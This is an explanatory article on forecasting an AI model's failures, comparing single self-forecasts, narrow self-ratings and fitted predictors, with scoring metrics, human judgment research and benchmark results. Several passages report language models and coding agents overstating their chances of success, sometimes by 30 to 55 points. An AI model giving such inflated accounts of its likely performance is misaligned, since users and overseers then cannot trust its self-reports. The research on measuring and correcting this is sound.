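# Predicting an AI model's failures: narrow self-reports, one overall self-forecast and fitted predictors

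## The three ways of predicting a model's failures and how they are scored

People use large language models to write code, answer questions and carry out long jobs on a computer. The models sometimes fail, and a failed answer can look much like a good one, so users would like to know how likely the model is to succeed at a given task. They can ask the model for a single probability of success. They can also ask it narrower questions, such as how hard the task is or how familiar the topic is, and use a statistical procedure to turn the answers into a probability. We don't yet know whether the narrower questions give better forecasts, and it is easy to reach the wrong conclusion because the statistical procedure can improve a forecast even when the questions add nothing.

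### One task, three forecasts

Suppose a model must write a Python function that reads a server log, with timestamps from several time zones, and returns the longest gap between two entries. Tests that the model cannot see decide whether the function works. Before the model writes any code, the user asks how likely it is to pass, and the model answers 90%. This is an *overall self-forecast*, also called a holistic one, because a single number covers everything that might go right or wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) collect forecasts of this kind. Their prompt shows the model a Python problem, tells it not to solve the problem yet, and warns that a later failure would be very costly. The model must reply with only a percentage, its chance of producing a correct solution in a single attempt.

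Now the user asks the same model other questions about the same task, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The model rates the difficulty at 7, its familiarity with the topic at 8 and the effort it expects to spend at 6. Each answer is a *narrow self-report*. None of them is a probability, and a task can be hard and still well within the model's ability. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses similar questions, asking the model how much effort it expended, how well it understood the problem and how it rates its ability to solve it. The question about confidence comes last so that it cannot influence the other ratings. The paper asks about the effort the model invested rather than the effort the task requires, on the grounds that the latter describes the task and leaves out the model's capability.

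Three ratings are not yet a forecast. Turning them into one is the job of a *fitted predictor*, a statistical model trained on tasks with known outcomes. Suppose the user has kept the ratings and the test results from several hundred earlier tasks. Logistic regression, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, finds the weights on the ratings that best match those results. With invented weights, it might compute

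$$z = 1.6 - 0.4 \times \text{difficulty} + 0.3 \times \text{familiarity} - 0.15 \times \text{effort}$$

For ratings of 7, 8 and 6 this gives z = 0.3, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) converts into a probability of 57%. This is the regression's estimate of the success rate for tasks with these ratings, and it does not appear in the model's output.

A fitted predictor can take many more inputs. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) ask a model roughly 50 follow-up questions after it has answered, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and record the probability it assigns to "yes" each time. They train a linear predictor on those probabilities and on the model's confidence before and after it sees its own answer, so one predictor combines overall and narrow questions. A fitted predictor can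 also use inputs other than the model's answers. An activation probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

### Before the attempt or after it

The user in the example asked everything in advance, so the answers are *pre-task reports*. A *post-task report* comes after the model has produced its solution. The two differ in the information available. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the timing this way for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own. Before execution, the forecaster gets the task description and read-only access to the code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it also gets the record of the work so far. Afterwards, it gets the finished change to the code. The forecaster is always a separate run of the same underlying model, so a difference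 between the stages cannot come from a difference in ability. Within a single reply, too, the position of a confidence statement determines what information the model can use to make it, as *CALIBER* (2026) explains.

A true pre-task report is hard to obtain because many models now reason at length in hidden text before they reply. On a short task, such a model can work out the whole solution in that text and then give an "advance" forecast about an answer it already has. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the hidden reasoning budget to zero in their single-step tasks. Post-task reports avoid this problem, but they come too late to save the resources used in the attempt.

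Timing also changes what a narrow question means. If a model rates effort before the task, it is guessing how much work the task will take, whereas afterwards it is describing work it has done. A comparison of overall forecasts and narrow reports should therefore collect both at the same time. Otherwise one may do better simply because the model had seen more when it answered.

### What is asked and what is fitted

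Between the 90% and 57% forecasts, the user narrowed the questions and added several hundred known outcomes. If 57% proves to be the better forecast, either change might explain the improvement.

The user could also have used the same outcomes to adjust the single overall forecast. Suppose the model gave some earlier tasks a 90% chance of passing their tests, and two thirds of them passed. The user can then read "90%" as 67% without asking any narrow questions. Adjusting stated probabilities to match observed outcomes is called *recalibration*. There are therefore four cases, since the user can ask narrow questions or ask for a single forecast, and can use either with or without past outcomes.

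| | Nothing fitted to outcomes | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall question | Raw overall forecast: take the 90% as stated | Recalibrated overall forecast: read 90% as 67%, the pass rate of earlier tasks with that forecast |
| Several narrow questions | Raw narrow reports: rank tasks by rated difficulty, or by a plain average of the ratings | Fitted narrow predictor: weight the ratings by regression on earlier results, which gives 57% |

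Cases in the same column differ only in the questions asked, while cases in the same row differ only in whether the predictor is fitted. A raw overall forecast and a fitted narrow predictor differ in both, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the questions from the effect of fitting. A fair comparison fits the overall forecast on the same labelled tasks as the narrow predictor, preferably with the same kind of statistical model, and tests both on new tasks that were not used to fit either. Bhattacharyya and colleagues fit a logistic regression on the confidence ratings alone and use it as the baseline for combinations of ratings.

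The unfitted column still matters because a team with a new kind of task and no test results can't fit a predictor. But someone still has to decide whether a high score on each rating predicts success or failure. High effort presumably signals a likely failure, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues reverse the effort scale before scoring it. A regression would learn the direction from the outcomes.

### Ranking, calibration and the Brier score

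To score a forecast, researchers must first define success. In one of their experiments, Barkan and colleagues count a function as correct only if it passes every test, whereas Bhattacharyya and colleagues set the threshold at half the tests for one set of programming problems. A forecast can look better or worse depending on the threshold.

Once every task has a label, a forecast can be good in two separate ways. One is *discrimination*, which is how well its scores rank successes above failures, regardless of their absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of successes above each possible cut-off against the share of failures above it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC more simply as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure,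 with ties counted as one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model attempts five tasks. It succeeds on three, for which it had stated 95%, 90% and 90%, and fails on two, for which it had stated 90% and 85%. This gives six pairs of one success and one failure. The success at 95% ranks above both failures. Each success at 90% ranks above the failure at 85% and ties with the failure at 90%. The success therefore ranks higher in four pairs and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

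*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. Of all the tasks for which a calibrated model states 70%, it completes 70%. The five forecasts above average 90% while the model succeeds on 60% of the tasks, so its *overconfidence*, the mean forecast minus the success rate, is 30 percentage points. An average like this can hide errors that run in opposite directions. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is meant to catch them. It sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the absolute gap between mean forecast and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of tasks:

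$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_k - \text{mean forecast}_k\,\bigr|$$

Here n<sub>k</sub> is the number of tasks in bin k and N is the total number of tasks. The five tasks give an ECE of 0.32 with a separate bin for each stated value and 0.30 with a single bin for all of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) criticise this dependence on the bins in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and note that a forecaster can push ECE towards zero by stating the overall success rate every time. Stating 60% for all five tasks gives an ECE of exactly zero, but it doesn't help in choosing between tasks, and the AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

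The *Brier score* takes both properties into account. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*). The five raw forecasts score 0.311. The constant 60% forecast scores better, at 0.240, even though it cannot tell one task from another.

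A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 shows where the 0.311 comes from. Let w<sub>k</sub> be the share of tasks that received the forecast p<sub>k</sub>, let q<sub>k</sub> be the success rate among them, and let ȳ be the success rate overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = C - R + U$$

C is the calibration error, the average of (p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>)² over the groups, weighted by each group's share w<sub>k</sub>. R is the resolution, the average of (q<sub>k</sub> − ȳ)² with the same weights. U is the uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ).

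*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) splits the expected squared error into calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Within a group with forecast p and success rate q, the expected squared error is p² − 2pq + q, which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over the groups, the first term is the calibration error and the second is uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model succeeds, so it is the same for every forecaster. Resolution measures how far the success rates at different forecasts spread around the average, and it is zero for a constant forecast. For the five tasks the sum is 0.178 − 0.107 + 0.240 = 0.311. The raw forecasts do carry information, which lowers the error by 0.107, but their calibration error adds 0.178.

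### What recalibration can repair

Subtracting 30 points from every forecast removes the average overconfidence. The forecasts are now 65%, 60% and 60% for the successes and 60% and 55% for the failures, so their mean is 60%, equal to the success rate. The ranking of the forecasts doesn't change, so AUROC is still 0.83. In the Brier score, calibration error falls from 0.178 to 0.088 while resolution stays at 0.107, so the total drops to 0.221, a little better than the constant forecast.

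Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve does not change under any strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts, and the usual recalibration methods are transformations of that kind, or nearly so. Platt scaling, as *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes it, fits a two-parameter logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to a held-out set of labelled cases. It preserves the order of the scores as long as the fitted curve rises. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It can merge neighbouring scores into a tie, which may change AUROC slightly, but it never reverses the order of two tasks. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one, meaning the old curve with its dents filled in by straight lines. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues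 (2026), in *proxymate*, a framework for checking stand-in measurements, conclude that subtraction can remove a systematic bias and Platt scaling can correct miscalibration, but poor discrimination requires a different score or a retrained model.

Kaddour and colleagues apply this reasoning to changes of prompt, and it also applies directly to changes of question. A prompt that makes a model more cautious may lower all its forecasts equally, which recalibration could also have done, or it may lower them more on the tasks it fails. If the forecasts for the three successes above fell by 20 points and those for the two failures by 40, the successes would be at 75%, 70% and 70% and the failures at 50% and 45%, and AUROC would rise to 1. Only an uneven shift like this adds information that the original forecasts lacked.

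Ranking is also the better test for narrow reports because a rating of 7 out of 10 does not mean a 70% probability. To score ratings for calibration, Bhattacharyya and colleagues rescale them so that the lowest observed value on each scale becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A 7 then becomes 0.67 if the model uses the whole scale from 1 to 10, but 0.40 if it only uses 5 to 10. AUROC is the same either way. Calibration still matters to a user who must decide whether an attempt is worth its price, or to a system that answers only when the forecast is high enough. But a few hundred labelled outcomes can correct much of the miscalibration in an overall forecast too, so better calibration alone is weak evidence that the narrower questions added information.

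Narrow reports therefore add information only if they improve on the ranking that the overall forecast already gives, but they can do this in combination with the forecast. In the five-task example, the model stated 90% for two successes and one failure, and recalibrating that number cannot separate the failure from the successes. Suppose the model had also rated the failed task 8 for difficulty and the other two 4. A predictor fitted to both answers could use the difficulty ratings to break the tie, which would raise AUROC from 0.83 to 1, even if difficulty ranked tasks badly in general.

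## Why several small judgments might beat one large one: theory and human evidence

Psychologists have studied a human version of this question since the 1920s. A psychiatrist, a parole board or an admissions committee can read a whole file and form one overall judgment, or someone can score the facts in the file separately and add up the scores with a formula. The formula has usually predicted at least as well as the expert. Whether this is also true of a model's judgments about itself depends on why the formula does so well.

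### Expert judgment against a formula

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts' predictions and those of a formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula matched or beat the expert in every comparison, even though many of the formulas used crude weights. Meehl distinguished the kind of information used from the way it is combined. For example, a nurse's impression that a patient seems withdrawn can go into an equation just as a test score can.

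One of the early studies, by Wittman in 1941, put impressions into a formula. Psychiatric staff predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman's scale combined 30 ratings of each patient, from the duration of the illness to whether the patient had an "anal" or "oral" character. The ratings were weighted by the importance earlier studies had given them, and the weights were not fitted to these patients' outcomes. Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right for 90% and the staff for 52%. Among those who did not improve, the scale was right for 85% and the staff for 49%. Over all 343 patients, the figures work out to about 81% and 45%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's score is too high, because staff also judged the outcomes.

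Later reviews found a smaller and less uniform advantage. Grove and Meehl summarise 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the expert. A study counted as favouring one method only if the margin was comparable to hit rates of 60% against 50%. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of that meta-analysis, puts the formula's average advantage at about 10%. In Ægisdóttir and colleagues' 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, the formula did better on 52% and the clinician on 10%, as Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

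Most of these formulas used test scores and life histories rather than the expert's own ratings. A 1972 study by Einhorn comes closer to asking one forecaster both narrow and overall questions. As Dawes (1979) describes it in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity. The overall rating had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, all of whom later died, but a regression on the features coded by the same doctors did predict survival time. Linear recalibration could not have made the overall rating predictive. However, the doctors were rating severity rather than forecasting survival directly.

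Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at integrating it. An applicant with a high test score and middling grades is hard to compare with one with the reverse, because the two scales have no common unit. A formula at least applies the same weights to every applicant.

### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgment as a lens. A person cannot see the outcome and must infer it from cues, so both the outcome and the judgment depend on the same cues. Researchers can therefore run two regressions, one that predicts the outcome from the cues and one that predicts the person's judgment from them. The correlation between judgment and outcome, r<sub>a</sub>, then splits into parts:

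$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

R<sub>e</sub> measures how well the cues predict the outcome, and R<sub>s</sub> measures how consistently the person follows a linear rule. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, so it is high when the person weights the cues properly. C is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions. It is positive when the person uses valid information missing from the list of cues, or combines the cues in a valid nonlinear way.

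If a regression makes the judgments instead, it follows the person's rule with perfect consistency, so R<sub>s</sub> becomes 1, the second term vanishes and the correlation with the outcome is G × R<sub>e</sub>. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks. On average G was 0.81, R<sub>e</sub> 0.79, R<sub>s</sub> 0.80 and C 0.05. People's judgments had a mean correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, and the models of those people reached 0.64. The 0.64 is an estimate from the same data, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only new cases can test it properly. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier meta-analyses did not correct for measurement error and similar artifacts.

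Psychologists use the term "bootstrapping" for replacing a judge with a model of that judge. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) worked out when this should succeed and tested it on 29 clinical psychologists, who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis in 861 patients using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. According to Dawes, the model beat the psychologist it was based on in 26 of the 29 cases, though the average correlation with the actual diagnoses rose only from 0.28 to 0.31.

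Noise may explain much of this. A person who judges the same file differently on Monday and Friday loses accuracy, and the regression averages those differences away. A language model can also give different forecasts when a user repeats a question, and averaging ten answers to the overall question would remove some of that noise. If ten narrow ratings beat one overall forecast, the improvement may come more from having ten answers than from asking narrower questions.

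### Equal weights

Dawes then asked whether the judge's weights mattered at all. With random weights, constrained only to point in the right direction, linear models did about as well as models of the judges. Equal weights did better still. The correlations with the outcome in four of the studies were:

| Task | Average judge | Model of the judge | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
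|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The committee's 0.19 in the last row comes from only 23 students, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Regression clearly wins only in the first row, where there were 78 patients per predictor. The grade studies had 90 students and 10 predictors, or nine students per predictor. According to Dawes, regression weights start to beat equal weights at 15 or 20 cases per predictor. By that rule, they would need about 60 labelled tasks to do so with three self-ratings, and up to 1,000 with the roughly 50 follow-up questions of Sam and colleagues.

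Equal weights also make sense only if the cues are on a common scale. Consistent with this, Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did worse than weighted linear formulas across their 136 studies.

### When an average beats its parts

A short calculation shows what equal weighting can gain. Rescale M ratings to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and turn them so that higher values should mean success. Let r<sub>i</sub> be the correlation of rating i with the outcome, and ρ the average correlation between pairs of ratings. The covariance of their sum with the standardised outcome is the sum of the r<sub>i</sub>. The variance of the sum is M, one for each rating, plus ρ for each of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

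$$\text{correlation of the average with the outcome} = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sqrt{M + M(M-1)\rho}}$$

If two ratings each correlate 0.4 with success and are uncorrelated with each other, their average correlates 0.8/√2 = 0.57 with success. If they correlate 0.8 with each other, their average correlates 0.8/√3.6 = 0.42 with success, hardly better than one rating alone. Adding more questions of the same kind can't raise that correlation above 0.4/√0.8 = 0.45. Averaging a 0.4 rating with an irrelevant, uncorrelated one gives 0.4/√2 = 0.28, which is worse than ignoring the second rating. If the user scores one of two uncorrelated 0.4 ratings backwards, their average has zero correlation with success.

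So a second rating improves an equal-weight average only if it is valid enough to pay for the noise it brings. Setting the two-rating formula above r<sub>1</sub> and solving for r<sub>2</sub> gives

$$r_2 > r_1\left(\sqrt{2 + 2\rho} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the first of two standardized ratings has a correlation of 0.4 with success. For their average to predict success better than the first rating alone, the second needs a correlation with success of at least 0.17 if the two ratings are independent, and at least 0.36 if they have a correlation of 0.8 with each other.

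Regression relaxes this condition because it can give the second rating a small weight or none. The best weight is proportional to r<sub>2</sub> − ρr<sub>1</sub>, so it is zero when the second rating correlates with success only as much as its correlation with the first would predict (r<sub>2</sub> = ρr<sub>1</sub>). If the first rating is the overall forecast and the second is a narrow report, the report then adds nothing to a linear predictor. A narrow report can help even when r<sub>2</sub> is zero, provided that it correlates with the forecast, because regression can subtract it to remove some of the forecast's irrelevant variation, which an equal-weight average cannot do.

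### Splitting an estimate into parts

Another way to ask smaller questions is to break a quantity into factors. To estimate the number of car accidents in a year, a person might estimate several simpler quantities and multiply them. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reports an early experiment with 151 people in which this method improved judgments, especially when people knew little about the subject.

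MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting an estimate into parts can also make it less accurate. They randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or in parts, and measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. Estimating in parts reduced error on five of the six problems with very large, uncertain answers. For annual car accidents in the United States, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to 1.9. But estimating in parts increased error on three of the other four problems, which had answers of about 4,000 or less. For annual immigration from Argentina, the typical error rose from a factor of 4.9 to 47.

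People disagreed as much about each part of the immigration problem as about the total, so splitting it did not make estimation easier. Errors in the same direction also compound. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend splitting only when the whole is very uncertain, the parts are easier to estimate and their errors are not correlated.

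For the log-reading function, a user could similarly ask the model for the probability that it will parse the timestamps correctly, then the probability that it will convert the time zones correctly if the parsing is right, and multiply the two. Ratings of difficulty and familiarity are not probabilities of successive steps, so a user cannot simply multiply them.

### How people judge what they know

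In his cue-utilization account, the psychologist Asher Koriat proposed that people infer the strength of their knowledge from cues, such as how familiar a question seems or how easily an answer comes to mind, because they cannot inspect it directly. The accuracy of their confidence therefore depends on how well those cues track the truth. For example, rereading a page makes it feel familiar, and a student may mistake this for being able to recall it in an exam.

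On this account, familiarity is one of the inputs to confidence. Asking about it separately could help if people weight the inputs badly, because a regression could weight them better. It would add little if the overall judgment already used them well, and the evidence on effort suggests that it does. David, Biwer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes*, combined studies in which learners reported their mental effort and judged how well they had learned. More effort went with lower judgments (a standardised coefficient of −0.19), and higher judgments went with better outcomes (0.29). Effort was related to outcomes only indirectly, through the judgments, with a coefficient of −0.05, close to the product of the other two. This is the case r<sub>2</sub> = ρr<sub>1</sub>, where adding the effort rating to a regression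 that already includes the overall judgment does not improve the prediction.

That result may depend on timing and task. Baars and Wijnia (2020), in *The Relation Between Student's Effort and Monitoring Judgments During Learning*, found that the link between effort and judgments was weaker when the judgments were about future performance, and stronger for problem solving than for memorising pairs of items. The link was no longer significant when experimenters gave learners goals that led them to choose where to put in more effort, so high effort does not always mean that a learner is having difficulty.

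The narrow ratings are also judgments, with errors of their own. Scheiter, Ackerman and Hoogerheide's *Looking at Mental Effort Appraisals through a Metacognitive Lens* (2020) argues that people rate their effort from heuristic cues, much as they rate their performance. Hoch and Sidi (2023) question whether effort ratings reliably reflect mental load. If several answers rely on the same misleading cue, they will be wrong together. MacGregor and Armstrong asked participants to rate their knowledge of each topic, their expected accuracy and the probability that their estimate was close. Across six problems, the average answers to the three questions correlated above 0.99. Individual answers probably correlate less strongly than these averages. But if two ratings each correlated 0.4 with success and 0.99 with each other, combining them would raise the correlation with success only to 0.401.

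### What an overall judgment can use

Meehl himself supplied the standard example against formulas. A table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. A person who knows this lowers the forecast to almost zero, while the table still gives 90%. In the programming example, the model might recognise a timestamp format that it often misreads. It could then rightly lower its overall forecast to 20% while barely changing its ratings of difficulty, familiarity and effort.

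The lens model equation allows for this through C. Suppose the listed cues predict the outcome only moderately, with R<sub>e</sub> = 0.5, and the judge follows them loosely, with R<sub>s</sub> = 0.5 and G = 0.8. A model of the judge then correlates 0.40 with the outcome. If the judge also has information outside the list, so that C = 0.3, the judge's correlation is 0.20 + 0.225 = 0.425, slightly higher than the model's. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean C of 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 with novices. They also found that replacing the judge with a model helped less when judges were more expert and when cues overlapped more.

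However, human experts have seldom predicted better than formulas, even with extra information. In most of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl summarise, the expert had all the information the formula used and more. In one of the older comparisons they describe, counsellors predicted first-year college grades after interviewing the students and reading several further test results. A formula with two inputs, an aptitude score and school grades, predicted about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

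Recht argues that the scoring almost guarantees this. When forecasts are scored by squared error, the best single forecast for a group of cases with identical recorded data is the group's success rate, so nobody who sees only those data can beat a rule that uses the true rates. The argument assumes that the past resembles the future, and a rule fitted to a few hundred cases uses only rough estimates of the rates. The argument also doesn't cover a forecaster who sees more than the recorded data. A language model reads the whole task before it gives an overall forecast, while a predictor fitted to three ratings uses only those three numbers. The user can remove that disadvantage by giving the predictor the overall forecast as a fourth input.

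### What each view predicts for a language model

If language models resemble Dawes's experts, they recognise the features of a task that matter but combine them badly. A regression on their narrow reports should then rank successes above failures better than the recalibrated overall forecast does. Even an equal-weight average should do well if the ratings are valid and scored so that higher values indicate likelier success. Under the lens model, a regression that predicts the language model's overall forecast from its narrow ratings should also rank tasks better than the forecast itself. Fitting this regression requires no test results.

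Suppose instead that the overall forecast already integrates the cues and draws on details that no questionnaire covers. Then the smoothed forecast should lose information, narrow reports alone should rank tasks worse than the overall forecast, and adding them to it should barely change AUROC. That premise is more plausible for language models than for people. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, people's weights matched the task less well when there were more than three cues (0.71 against 0.88). This may reflect a limit on how much a person can consider at once, which a language model might not share.

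According to cue-utilization theory, whether several small judgments beat one large one should depend on the task and on when the judgments are made. Familiarity should mislead on tasks that look routine but contain an unusual requirement, and it should inflate the overall forecast on the same tasks. Effort reports should be more useful after an attempt than before it. Experimenters have already found that simply averaging a model's self-ratings hurts prediction. This is evidence against weighting the ratings equally, but a regression might still be able to use them.

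## Experiments that ask for one overall probability of success

Narrower questions can help only if the overall forecast misses information that helps predict success. How much it misses varies greatly by task. On trivia questions, a model's stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but on long coding jobs it often does little better than guessing.

Many of these experiments build on two measures from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the probability a model gives, before answering, that it can answer a question. P(True) is the probability it gives, in a separate step, that an answer it has already produced is correct.

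### Forecasts before the attempt

Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on the 1,140 Python problems in the BigCodeBench benchmark, and separately had each model attempt the problems. Every model overestimated its success rate, and most ranked the problems better than chance. Within the Llama and GPT families, models that did better on general ability tests were no less overconfident and no better at ranking the problems. The more capable Claude models improved on both counts, but from a low starting point, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

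A newer experiment covers harder tasks, in which a model must configure systems, repair code or process data by typing commands into a terminal. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model saw only the task description and forecast its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the five forecasts. They then ran each model 32 times on every task, so they could compare forecasts with success rates rather than with single outcomes. The results on the easier of their two benchmarks, which has 100 tasks, were:

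| Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The constant forecast in the last column is each model's own success rate, and it scores better than the forecasts of all three models. Much of the difference is due to overconfidence. Subtracting a model's mean overconfidence b from each of its forecasts lowers its Brier score by b², to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26 for the three models. The corrected forecasts do roughly as well as the constant, so they seem to contain little usable information about individual tasks. They may still contain some, because a fuller recalibration could also shrink the spread of the forecasts, and Suvarna and colleagues do not report AUROC.

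Individual tasks show both good and bad self-knowledge. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts. On another, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

The repeated attempts also show that chance limits the highest possible AUROC. GLM-5.2 solved 92% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts, well above its success rate on a single attempt, so it must sometimes fail tasks that it can solve. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Even a forecaster that knew these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.90, because the model would fail some of the easy tasks and solve some of the hard ones. A forecast with an AUROC of 0.60 should therefore be compared with a maximum somewhat below 1.

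### Before, during and after a long coding job

Kaddour and colleagues followed three coding agents through 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs that change 107 lines in about four files on average. After the work, GPT-5.2-Codex gave a mean forecast of 73% and had succeeded on 35% of the tasks. The figures were 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The agents' AUROCs, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them, were:

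| Agent | Before the work | After it, ordinary review | After it, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

For all three agents, the forecast made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewer could see the finished code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, the advance forecast was 45% because the model was unsure of a setting's exact name. The reviewer saw a tidy implementation and gave it 82%, but it failed.

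The differences are too small to be conclusive. Each agent succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks, so most intervals range from chance performance or worse to fairly good performance. Halving their width would take about four times as many tasks. Gemini's advance forecasts also averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

Combining the two forecasts did not reliably help either. Taking the higher of the advance forecast and the ordinary review gave AUROCs of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, the best for each, but only 0.51 for Gemini. It also made all three agents more overconfident. Taking the lower one reduced overconfidence but gave AUROCs of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.53. With so few successes, the best of several combining rules may have scored highest by luck.

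Forecasts made during the work fell as it went on. Between the quarter and three-quarter points, GPT's mean forecast dropped from 67% to 47% and Claude's from 58% to 17%, which is below its actual success rate. Forecasts fell about as much on successes as on failures, so the drop was mostly uninformative. Claude's AUROC declined from 0.62 to 0.52, GPT's stayed near 0.53, and only Gemini's improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

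Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in confidence. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs, and asked for a new forecast after every tool call, up to a limit of 70. They told the models that accurate forecasts mattered more than success, but all the Claude Sonnet models still grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and they also differed in who made the forecast. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent to judge its own unfinished work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the record to a separate run of the model and prompted it to look for signs of confusion, which may have lowered its confidence.

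Four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after submission than after the first tool call, as measured by AUROC. The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting level. They quickly became confident on tasks they would go on to solve, then slowly became confident on tasks they would fail. Several of them ranked tasks better again after reflecting on their submitted work. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

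Forecasts made during an attempt should be compared with a simple count of the steps taken so far, because failing attempts tend to run longer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests small Qwen2.5 agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Among attempts at the same task, the agents' stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.65, while the step count reached 0.68 to 0.75. In the first few steps, the agents' confidence separated easier tasks from harder ones with an AUROC of about 0.83, but it separated successful attempts from failed ones at the same task with an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.61.

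### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The bug-finding review in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment moves towards a narrower question. The ordinary reviewer judged whether the code was correct, while the bug-finding reviewer had to look for and list edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving a probability. The bug-finding review reduced overconfidence from 39 to 26 percentage points for GPT, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude.

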